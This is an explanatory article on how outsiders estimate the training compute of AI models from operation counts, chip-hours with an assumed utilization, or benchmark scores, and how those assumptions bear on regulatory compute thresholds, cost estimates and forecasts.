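In normal operation, each GPU in the test ran at about 450 trillion FLOP/s. If this counts only model FLOPs, MFU was about 45 percent, which is higher than Llama 3's, even though Llama 3 trained on a sixth as many GPUs. Over the whole run, including time lost to failures, utilization would be about 20 percent with full restarts and 36 percent with the new method. At this scale, failures could therefore waste more of the cluster's capacity than a moderately inefficient training step, without lowering the reported MFU.

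The 44 percent estimate depends heavily on the failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues assume nearly three times as many failures per server as in the 32,000-GPU job, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the smaller job's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight per server would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and 10-minute recoveries would leave 80 percent of the time for training even without the new method. However, their calculation for full restarts leaves out the steps that the cluster would have to repeat after each failure. Including those steps would bring the result below 44 percent at the assumed failure rate.

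## How do outsiders estimate the computation behind a model?

Analysts count the operations directly if they know a model's size and how much text it trained on. If they know only the chips and how long the run lasted, they multiply the chips' peak speed by that time and an assumed utilization. If the developer has disclosed neither, they compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute they know. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, describes all three methods.

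When a developer publishes the total computation used to train a model, Epoch AI records that figure in its database. The database counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, as most chip specifications do, and counts operations the same way in every number format. Two runs with the same total can therefore differ in cost if one used FP8 and the other BF16.

### Counting operations

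For language models, the count uses the familiar rule of six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

If a model trains on the same text more than once, analysts count the computation each time. For networks other than transformers, they add up the operations in each layer's forward pass, then multiply the total by three to include the backward pass.

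Epoch AI prefers this method when the data are available, because hardware-based estimates usually require an assumption about utilization. Downtime and repeated steps also don't affect the count, since neither changes the number of tokens the finished model was trained on.

Detailed counts can still contain mistakes. In a worked example, Epoch AI estimates that training Google's original 2017 transformer took 7.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. But the calculation gives each attention block an input of 64 numbers per token, the size of a single attention head, when the model uses 1,024. With 1,024, the same formulas give 9.3 × 10¹⁸, a third more. The simple rule, applied to the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is closer to the corrected figure than Epoch AI's original count.

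### Chips, time and an assumed utilization

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Epoch AI demonstrates it on iGPT-L, one version of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that generates images. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning one V100 GPU for 2,500 days or any equivalent combination. It did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers, as a large company would probably have used them in 2020, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed utilization of 30 percent and 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is:

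2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI considers utilization of 30 to 50 percent typical of large distributed runs. If a developer does not report utilization, Epoch AI's analysts choose a value based on comparable models from about the same time. They have few models to compare, since Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 when it looked for a trend.

The estimate is proportional to the assumed utilization. The ImageGPT estimate falls to 5.4 × 10²¹ at 20 percent and rises to 1.35 × 10²² at 50 percent. An analyst who assumes 40 percent for a run that achieved 20 percent overstates its computation twofold. Using the FP8 peak for a BF16 run doubles the estimate again, so the two mistakes together make it four times too high.

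An analyst has to choose the utilization and the peak together, because the 30 to 50 percent range comes mostly from 16-bit training. DeepSeek-V3 trained largely in FP8, but using the FP8 peak makes the estimate worse. Multiplying its chip-hours by 40 percent of that peak gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 2.3 times the number obtained by counting. The same utilization with the BF16 peak gives 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is only 15 percent too high.

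### Inference from benchmark scores

The benchmark method estimates a model's training compute without hardware details. Epoch AI's analysts plot benchmark scores against training compute for models whose compute is known. They fit an S-shaped curve to the points and read off the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model they are estimating. They repeat this for several benchmarks and take the median estimate.

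Training methods improve, so a newer model can match an older one's scores with less computation. The curve then overestimates the newer model's training computation. To reduce this error, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models that used computation at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and score higher than expected for their training computation.

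To test the method, the analysts left out one model with known training compute at a time and estimated its compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The table shows four of the tests.

| Model left out | Known training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
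| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

A typical error of a factor of 2.2 is about as large as the error from assuming 40 percent utilization for a run that achieved 18 percent. The hardware method is therefore usually the better choice for a closed model with reliable reports about its chips and training time, even if its utilization is poorly known.

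### Confidence bands

Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they could be, in either direction, with 90 percent confidence.

| Label | Margin of error | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer reported everything, or little more than the utilization is missing |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Other details are ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are themselves rough guesses |

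The factor of 3 is half an order of magnitude, and the factor of 31 is one and a half. Epoch AI's example for the middle label is MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the Tensor Cores, which could change the estimate fourfold. The example for the widest band is GPT-4, whose training time and hardware Epoch AI knows only from secondhand reports.

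These bands are much wider than the utilization range. Changing the assumed utilization from 30 to 50 percent changes an estimate by a factor of 1.7, while a "Confident" estimate may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction. If an analyst assumes 40 percent utilization, that margin still covers a run that achieved as little as 13 percent.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Some developers publish enough detail for analysts to estimate the computation in the same training run both by counting operations and by using the hardware method. Dividing the counted operations by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed during the run gives the utilization that an outsider should have assumed in the hardware method.

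For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI counts 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens at six operations per parameter per token. Meta reports more than 15 trillion tokens and 30.84 million H100-hours of training. At the BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The run therefore used 35 percent of that capacity.

This estimate of 35 percent is close to the run-wide utilization of at least 37 percent implied by Meta's MFU and effective training time. The count of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs leaves out attention. Including attention would raise the estimate to about 36 percent if we count only the token pairs the causal mask allows, and to 37 or 38 percent if we count all pairs.

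The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours of pretraining. The estimated training computation is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is 35 percent of what the chips could have done in that time at their BF16 peak and 17 percent at their FP8 peak.

The two models' figures agree by coincidence, since the models differ in design, chips and number format. The DeepSeek figure may not include downtime. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. The company therefore probably calculated the total from its normal training speed, in which case the 35 percent is an MFU and the figure for the whole run, including downtime, is somewhat lower. The difference cannot be large, because 2.664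 million GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs is 54 days, and DeepSeek reports that pretraining took less than two months.

### Does 30 to 50 percent still fit?

Both runs are near the bottom of the usual range. Beam, whose pretraining took 3.23 million GPU-hours, is well below it. The table shows what an outsider would have estimated for each run from the chip-hours alone, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their BF16 peak.

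| Model | Chip-hours | Counted operations | Hardware estimate at 40% | Overestimate | Correct utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.66 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 times | 35% |
| Beam | 3.23 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 times | 13% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Beam took almost the same number of operations, but the hardware method would give an estimate nearly three times as high for Beam. Even assuming 30 percent utilization, the low end of the usual range, would overstate Beam's computation by a factor of 2.3. Assuming 40 percent would overstate it by slightly more than the factor of 3 that a "Confident" label allows, even though every other detail would be known.

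*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained with far fewer chip-hours. It reports about 235,000 A100-hours of pretraining at an average MFU of 21 percent, with a peak of 31 percent. The average implies about 5.5 × 10²² operations. An outsider who assumed 40 percent would have estimated almost twice as many.

Epoch AI's documentation still gives 30 to 50 percent. However, its analysts Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining when they estimated the training costs of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles of a skewed distribution with a median of about 23 percent.

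Denain and Wu present this as an exception for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. That explains only part of the evidence, because DeepSeek-V3 trained on H800s and reached the top of Denain and Wu's range, while Beam and EngGPT2 fell below 30 percent on other chips. Beam's low figures are probably due more to its sparse design and interruptions than to its hardware.

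Downtime is another reason to assume a utilization below the published MFUs when estimating computation from total chip-hours. For a recent mixture-of-experts model, 15 to 35 percent of the BF16 peak is a better starting assumption than 30 to 50 percent, though four runs are too few to establish a new default.

### Testing a claimed training cost

An outsider can use the same figures to check whether a developer could have trained a model for the price it claims. Denain and Wu give the formula:

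cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, including $5.328 million for pretraining. The total is based on a rental price of $2 per H800-hour and excludes earlier research and experiments.

At 100 percent of the BF16 peak, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 920,000 H800-hours and cost $1.85 million. At 100 percent of the FP8 peak, they would cost half as much. DeepSeek's claimed cost is well above the minimum the hardware allows, and it corresponds to a utilization that other developers have also achieved. If the company had claimed $1 million for pretraining, the run would have needed 185 percent of the BF16 peak, which is impossible, or 92 percent of the FP8 peak, which is not credible.

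Passing this test makes a claim plausible but does not prove it. Anyone can check the parameter count, because DeepSeek published the model, but the token count and GPU-hours are the company's own figures. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens in the same time, utilization would have been 69 percent of the BF16 peak but only 35 percent of the FP8 peak, so an outsider could not have ruled out the higher token count.

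Analysts sometimes estimate the number of operations from the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI uses this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For example, $30 million would rent 15 million H100-hours at $2 each. In BF16, those hours would deliver 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization and half as many at 20 percent.

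### Taking the Grok 4 estimate apart

For most of the largest models, outsiders have to infer even the hardware and training time. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10²⁵ operations in training. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision and gave no number for eight of the models.

xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, shows how many assumptions such an estimate can contain. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI puts the chip time at 246 million H100-hours. That is equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days. The analysts started from what they knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and assumed how much xAI had scaled up training since then.

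Much of the information about Grok 3 comes from Elon Musk. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes a post in which he wrote that pretraining took "10X more compute than Grok 2". The article infers from the timing that xAI used its Colossus cluster of about 100,000 H100s. R&D World reports that Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours. It also reports that xAI described Colossus as ten times as powerful as its previous supercomputer, while Musk said the factor could be closer to 15.

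Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Musk's factor of 10 would therefore put Grok 3 at 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while his factor of 15 would put it at 4.5 × 10²⁶, close to the 4.6 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI lists. It is unclear whether either factor refers to operations, chip-hours or the capacity of the cluster.

xAI disclosed that it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Outsiders can't calculate a total from this ratio without knowing the amount for Grok 3. Epoch AI acknowledges that xAI's statements are often vague and that the numbers of operations and GPU-hours are both very uncertain.

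The two published totals, 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ operations, also imply a utilization. H100s running at their BF16 peak could perform 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the run would have achieved 57 percent of the BF16 peak, or 29 percent of the FP8 peak. No large run has reported a run-wide BF16 utilization as high as 57 percent, so the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ is reasonable only if xAI did much of the work in FP8 or the run took more than 246 million chip-hours.

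If Grok 4 was instead trained in BF16 at Llama 3.1's 35 percent utilization, the same GPU-hours would give 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If half of those hours also went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the total would be 2.0 × 10²⁶. The published estimate could therefore be 2.5 times too high even if the GPU-hour count is correct.

Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It gets this figure both by multiplying the H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour and by adding the cost of electricity to the value that purchased chips would lose during the run. The agreement is good evidence that the hourly price is realistic, but both calculations use the same assumed chip time, so an error in it would make both wrong.

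### Two answers for GPT-4.5

Outsiders have used two very different methods to study OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a closed model from early 2025. The list of large models gives it 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a third party's analysis and satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It also estimated that training took 90 to 165 days.

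Combined, the low figures give 86 million H100-hours, and the high ones give 396 million. At 40 percent of the BF16 peak, those totals imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or two to nine times the benchmark estimate. At 20 percent utilization, the low end would be 6.2 × 10²⁵, just low enough to agree with the benchmark estimate. That estimate is probably too low, since it would be right only if the cluster was the smallest plausible size and the run was inefficient.

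For its spending study, Epoch AI multiplied the H100-hours by a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. It did not convert them into operations, so it did not need a utilization figure. If an analyst already has the chip-hours and wants only the cost, introducing utilization adds uncertainty for no benefit.

### Reinforcement learning

Until recently, analysts could ignore post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Even a tenfold error in the post-training estimate would have changed the total by only about 10 percent. In late 2024, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused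 on post-training a smaller model.

The computation used in reinforcement learning is hard to estimate because the model generates much of its own training text, and generating text uses the chips inefficiently. The developer of *EngGPT2* calculated that post-training took about 4,000 A100-hours and 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, the chips ran at 8 percent of their peak, compared with 21 percent in pretraining.

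The main text of Denain and Wu puts typical utilization for reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent, but the appendix puts it at 1 to 10 percent. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10 and about 3 percent, so the choice of range changes the estimated cost of a given amount of reinforcement learning about threefold.

For Beam, the same choice determines whether reinforcement learning is estimated to have taken more or less computation than pretraining. According to the figures in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. The table assumes the same peak throughput per GPU for both.

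| Assumed utilization | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 × 10²³ | 0.2 times |
| 5% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 times |
| 10% | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 times |
| 40% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 times |

Counting operations gives an idea of which row is realistic. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. With 23.4 billion active parameters, that is 187 billion operations per token. Beam generated more than 100 million rollouts. If the average rollout contained 50,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the total would be about 9.4 × 10²³ operations, or 1.6 percent of the peak. To reach 20 percent, the average rollout would have had to contain about 600,000 tokens.

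This count leaves out the computation for attention, which can be substantial in long texts, but doubling the result would still give only about 3 percent. Beam's utilization therefore seems more likely to be in the low single digits than in the 5 to 20 percent range in Denain and Wu's main text. An analyst who applied the pretraining range to all of Beam's GPU-hours would overstate its total computation several times.

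For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took 1 to 30 percent as much computation as training the underlying model. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know, but its upper end may be too low for newer models. Analysts also have to decide what to include in the total. Epoch AI points out that if a larger model writes training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count toward the smaller one's compute.

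### Estimates from power use

Companies and journalists often describe data centers by their electrical power instead of their chips. To convert one into the other, analysts reverse the formula that Epoch AI uses for the power draw of a training run:

power = chips × power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and network equipment around each GPU, and facility overhead is mainly cooling. The documentation's factors for 2025 are 1.82 for server overhead and 1.08 for facility overhead. Each 700-watt H100 then requires 1,376 watts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 of them. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used factors of 2.03 and 1.2, which would give about 59,000 for the same site. It also assumed that average draw during training is three quarters of the peak. If the 100 megawatts were the average draw instead of the site's capacity,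 the estimate would therefore rise to about 78,000.

The type of chip matters even more when estimating a company's whole fleet. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The analysts assumed that the mix of chips OpenAI bought each year matched the mix NVIDIA sold. The same power would have supported only about 1.3 million H100s if OpenAI had used no other chip, or the equivalent of 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s, which do more arithmetic per watt.

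Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. For the end of 2025, spending implies 1.64 million H100 equivalents, almost the same as the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the estimates differ more, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which are not made by NVIDIA. OpenAI also had an interest in how the comparison looked to its investors.

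An analyst who starts from a company's power supply has to guess the share of computing capacity that went to one model, as well as the training time and the utilization. If 1.74 million H100s trained one model for 90 days at 40 percent of their BF16 peak, they would perform 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than five times the reported total for GPT-6 Astra. But companies use much of their capacity to serve customers and run experiments.

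In principle, outsiders could also estimate utilization from power draw, since a chip that does more arithmetic draws more power. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (August 2026), Enskat and Wiesner tested how closely MFU and power are related. They wanted to predict a training run's power use from its MFU before anyone builds the cluster. They trained small models in almost 3,000 runs on six types of GPU, one GPU at a time, with different batch sizes, sequence lengths and number formats.

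A straight line fitted the relation between MFU and power on every GPU, but each GPU type needed its own line. The predicted power was wrong by about 10 percent on average. When Enskat and Wiesner fitted a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size, the error fell to about 1 percent, but they measured it on the same data they used to fit the lines.

The relation did not hold when a batch contained only one sequence. Reducing the batch from 128 sequences to one lowered the A100's MFU from 28.1 to 0.4 percent, but its power draw fell only from 307 to 189 watts. With so little text to process, the chip spent most of its time fetching numbers from memory, which also uses power.

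The errors are larger than they appear when an outsider estimates MFU from power. On the A100, each percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 watts. The average error of 11 percent is about 34 watts at full load, which equals between seven and eight percentage points of MFU. A run estimated at 30 percent could easily have been at 22 or 38 percent. The more accurate lines require the batch size and number format, which outsiders often do not know.

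Computation is harder to estimate from power use in a cluster, for a reason that tests on single GPUs cannot capture. In the largest cluster that Fernandez and colleagues tested, throughput fell but power per GPU hardly did, so an analyst relying on electricity use would have missed almost all of the loss.

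## What depends on the assumed utilization in law, cost estimates and forecasts?

Some laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. When outsiders know only a run's chips and length, their estimate of whether a model exceeds that threshold can depend on the utilization they assume. The assumption also affects estimates of training costs and forecasts of how large future runs will be, but most of those conclusions would hold even if the assumed utilization were halved.

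### The thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists the resulting duties. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

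California's threshold is ten times as high. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report with each release and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

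### Which side of the line?

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At their BF16 peak, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

| Utilization over the run | Training compute after 30 days (FLOP) | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 59 |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 39 |
| 39% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 30 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 23 |

A 30-day training run on 10,000 H100s reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 39 percent utilization, which is in the middle of the range that analysts usually assume. At the same utilization, a 30-day run on 100,000 H100s reaches California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

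The assumed utilization matters more the closer a model's training run came to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The next table gives the utilization at which each model's pretraining would have reached that threshold, calculated from its chip-hours and the chips' peak BF16 throughput.

| Model | Utilization needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Actual utilization | Counted operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 35% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
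| Beam | 38% | 13% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 105% | 35% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining is below it under any reasonable utilization assumption. An outsider who assumed 40 percent utilization for Beam would have estimated its pretraining compute at just above the threshold, when the true figure was a third of the threshold.

Beam's reinforcement learning makes it less certain which side of the EU line the model falls on. Beam would have crossed the line if the GPUs averaged more than about 12 percent utilization in that stage, even without counting midtraining. Utilization in the low single digits seems more likely and would keep Beam below the line.

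Developers avoid this problem if they plan a run by model size and number of tokens, because those two numbers fix the training compute. Higher utilization then only shortens the run. If they instead plan to train for a fixed time, total compute depends on how well the software performs. In the 30-day example, a developer that expected 35 percent utilization would plan for 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If utilization turned out a quarter higher, the run would use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold.

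### How providers should count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate training compute by counting operations or by using the hardware method. The guidelines prescribe no utilization figure for the hardware method. Providers should use the utilization they achieved or expect to achieve, and they have to document their assumptions.

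The guidelines call this factor "GPU utilisation", but monitoring tools use the same name for the share of time in which a chip runs any code. A provider that entered a monitor's reading of 100 percent for a run with 40 percent MFU would overstate its training compute by a factor of 2.5. The duration in the formula covers the whole period of use, so the right figure is the utilization over the whole run, including downtime.

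The European Commission assumes 50 percent utilization in two worked examples. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours, and about 10²³ FLOP for an image model that took 200,000 A100-hours. These examples help justify a separate, lower threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. Halving the utilization would halve both results, but the Commission's six other examples don't depend on utilization, and they range from 7.5 × 10²² to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which supports a threshold of roughly the same size.

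An estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgment, the true figure is within 30 percent of it. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that actually used 1.1 × 10²⁵. If its other numbers are exact, a provider that assumes 40 percent utilization stays within the margin as long as it achieves between 28 and 52 percent.

Providers do not have to count recomputation, which repeats the forward pass and can increase the total by up to a third. A model that required 8 × 10²⁴ model FLOPs could therefore have a hardware total of 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, although the repeated work does not make it more capable. A provider that measures utilization with chip counters has to subtract this work.

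The *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, also excludes recomputation. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. This limit is stricter than the Commission's 30 percent, but it applies only to operations left out of a count. The error from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token can exceed 5 percent. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the rule's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6 percent.

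The Frontier Model Forum also describes a rough method that multiplies chip-days by the peak rate, without mentioning utilization. This amounts to assuming 100 percent utilization, so the result is an upper limit. It can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above one. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, the method gives 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the BF16 peak, which is below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the FP8 peak, which is not.

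| | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Not counted | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Number formats | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | Integer and floating-point operations |
| Failed or discarded work | Failed experiments not counted | Discarded versions not counted | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | Approximations under 5% | Not mentioned |

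California's SB 53 does not specify whether recomputed operations count toward its compute threshold. With full recomputation, a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ model FLOPs could fall above the threshold if the state counts those operations, or below it if the state does not.

There is more disagreement about whether to count the computation models use to generate training text. The European Commission counts the forward passes that produce the text, including those for discarded samples, unless the text is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the computation for text that could be reused to train other models, because a developer that bought the same text would not have to count it. They would include the computation for text produced in reinforcement learning, because that text depends on the current state of the model being trained. *Practical Principles for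 AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the computation a project uses, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

### Cost estimates

Analysts who know how many operations a model's training took, but not its chip-hours, have to divide by an assumed utilization to estimate the cost, so halving the assumed utilization doubles the estimate. At $2 per H100-hour, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16 would cost $14 million at 40 percent utilization and $28 million at 20 percent. For a model at California's threshold, the figures are $140 million and $281 million.

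The assumed utilization affects trends in cost less than it affects the cost estimates themselves. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the true utilization had been half the assumed figure for every model, costs estimated from the number of operations would double, but their growth rate would stay the same. Costs would reach any given level, such as $1 billion, nine or ten months earlier.

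Epoch AI's later estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 does not depend on the assumed utilization, because the analysts started from chip-hours. Halving the assumed utilization would lower only the estimate of training compute, from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still well above California's threshold.

Denain and Wu's 2026 study depends on the assumed utilization. It concluded that final training runs account for a minority of what MiniMax and Z.ai spend on computation for research and development. Halving the assumed utilization would double the estimated cost of those runs. With the total budget unchanged, the conclusion would still hold for a company only if the original estimate put its final runs at less than a quarter of that spending.

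### Model counts and forecasts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will pass various compute thresholds by 2030. The researchers first project the size of the largest training run each year from investment in hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. They then estimate the number of smaller runs from how compute has been distributed among models since 2010.

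Utilization affects how much computing speed a dollar buys. The forecast assumes 20 to 60 percent utilization for the H100 and starts from the equivalent of 50 percent of the chip's BF16 peak, or 25 percent of its FP8 peak. That starting point is about 495 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, which looks somewhat optimistic because Llama 3.1 405B achieved roughly 350 trillion over its whole run.

In the median scenario, about 30 notable models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Halving utilization would halve the compute of every projected run, which has the same effect on the count as doubling the threshold. The forecast has just over 100 models above 10²⁷ FLOP by 2030, so the number above 2 × 10²⁶ should lie between 100 and 235, or at about 180 by rough interpolation.

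Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many more models or raise their thresholds over time, and this conclusion would still hold with 180 models. The other scenarios range from 61 to 528 models, a much wider spread than utilization alone would cause. The researchers also found that hardware efficiency mattered little to the forecast. Their uncertainty about investment in 2030 spans a factor of about 300, compared with a factor of 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and training time.

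*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the lower EU threshold by the end of 2028. This suggests the same problem for regulators.

The assumed utilization also has a fairly small effect on when AI developers reach a given training scale. In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the first run above 10²⁸ FLOP comes in 2028. Halving utilization would delay that run by five or six months. The choice of scenario matters more, since the run comes in 2027 in the aggressive scenario and 2029 in the conservative one.

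A steady decline in utilization would have a larger effect in the long run, because it would slow growth itself. If utilization fell from 40 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2030, annual growth would drop from 4.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis gives some reason to expect a decline, since it suggests that H100 clusters would begin to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

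### Does the uncertainty undermine compute thresholds?

Supporters of thresholds can point out that developers rarely need to guess their utilization. Erben and colleagues argue that the high cost of computation gives every major developer a reason to track its spending and efficiency carefully. Developers also know the model's size and the number of training tokens, so they can count operations without relying on utilization.

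A factor-of-two error in either direction matters only for models whose compute is between half and twice the threshold. The EU system is also somewhat flexible near the threshold, since the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether GPT-4.5 exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimated chips and training time imply more than that at 40 percent utilization but not necessarily at 20 percent, and the estimate from benchmark scores is below the threshold.

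*FLOP Around and Find Out*, an online article about verifying training compute, argues that current thresholds depend entirely on what developers report. This overlooks the Commission's power to request documents and information, though that power helps little if the documents are false. Uncertain utilization makes thresholds harder to enforce, but a developer with accurate records can still apply them.

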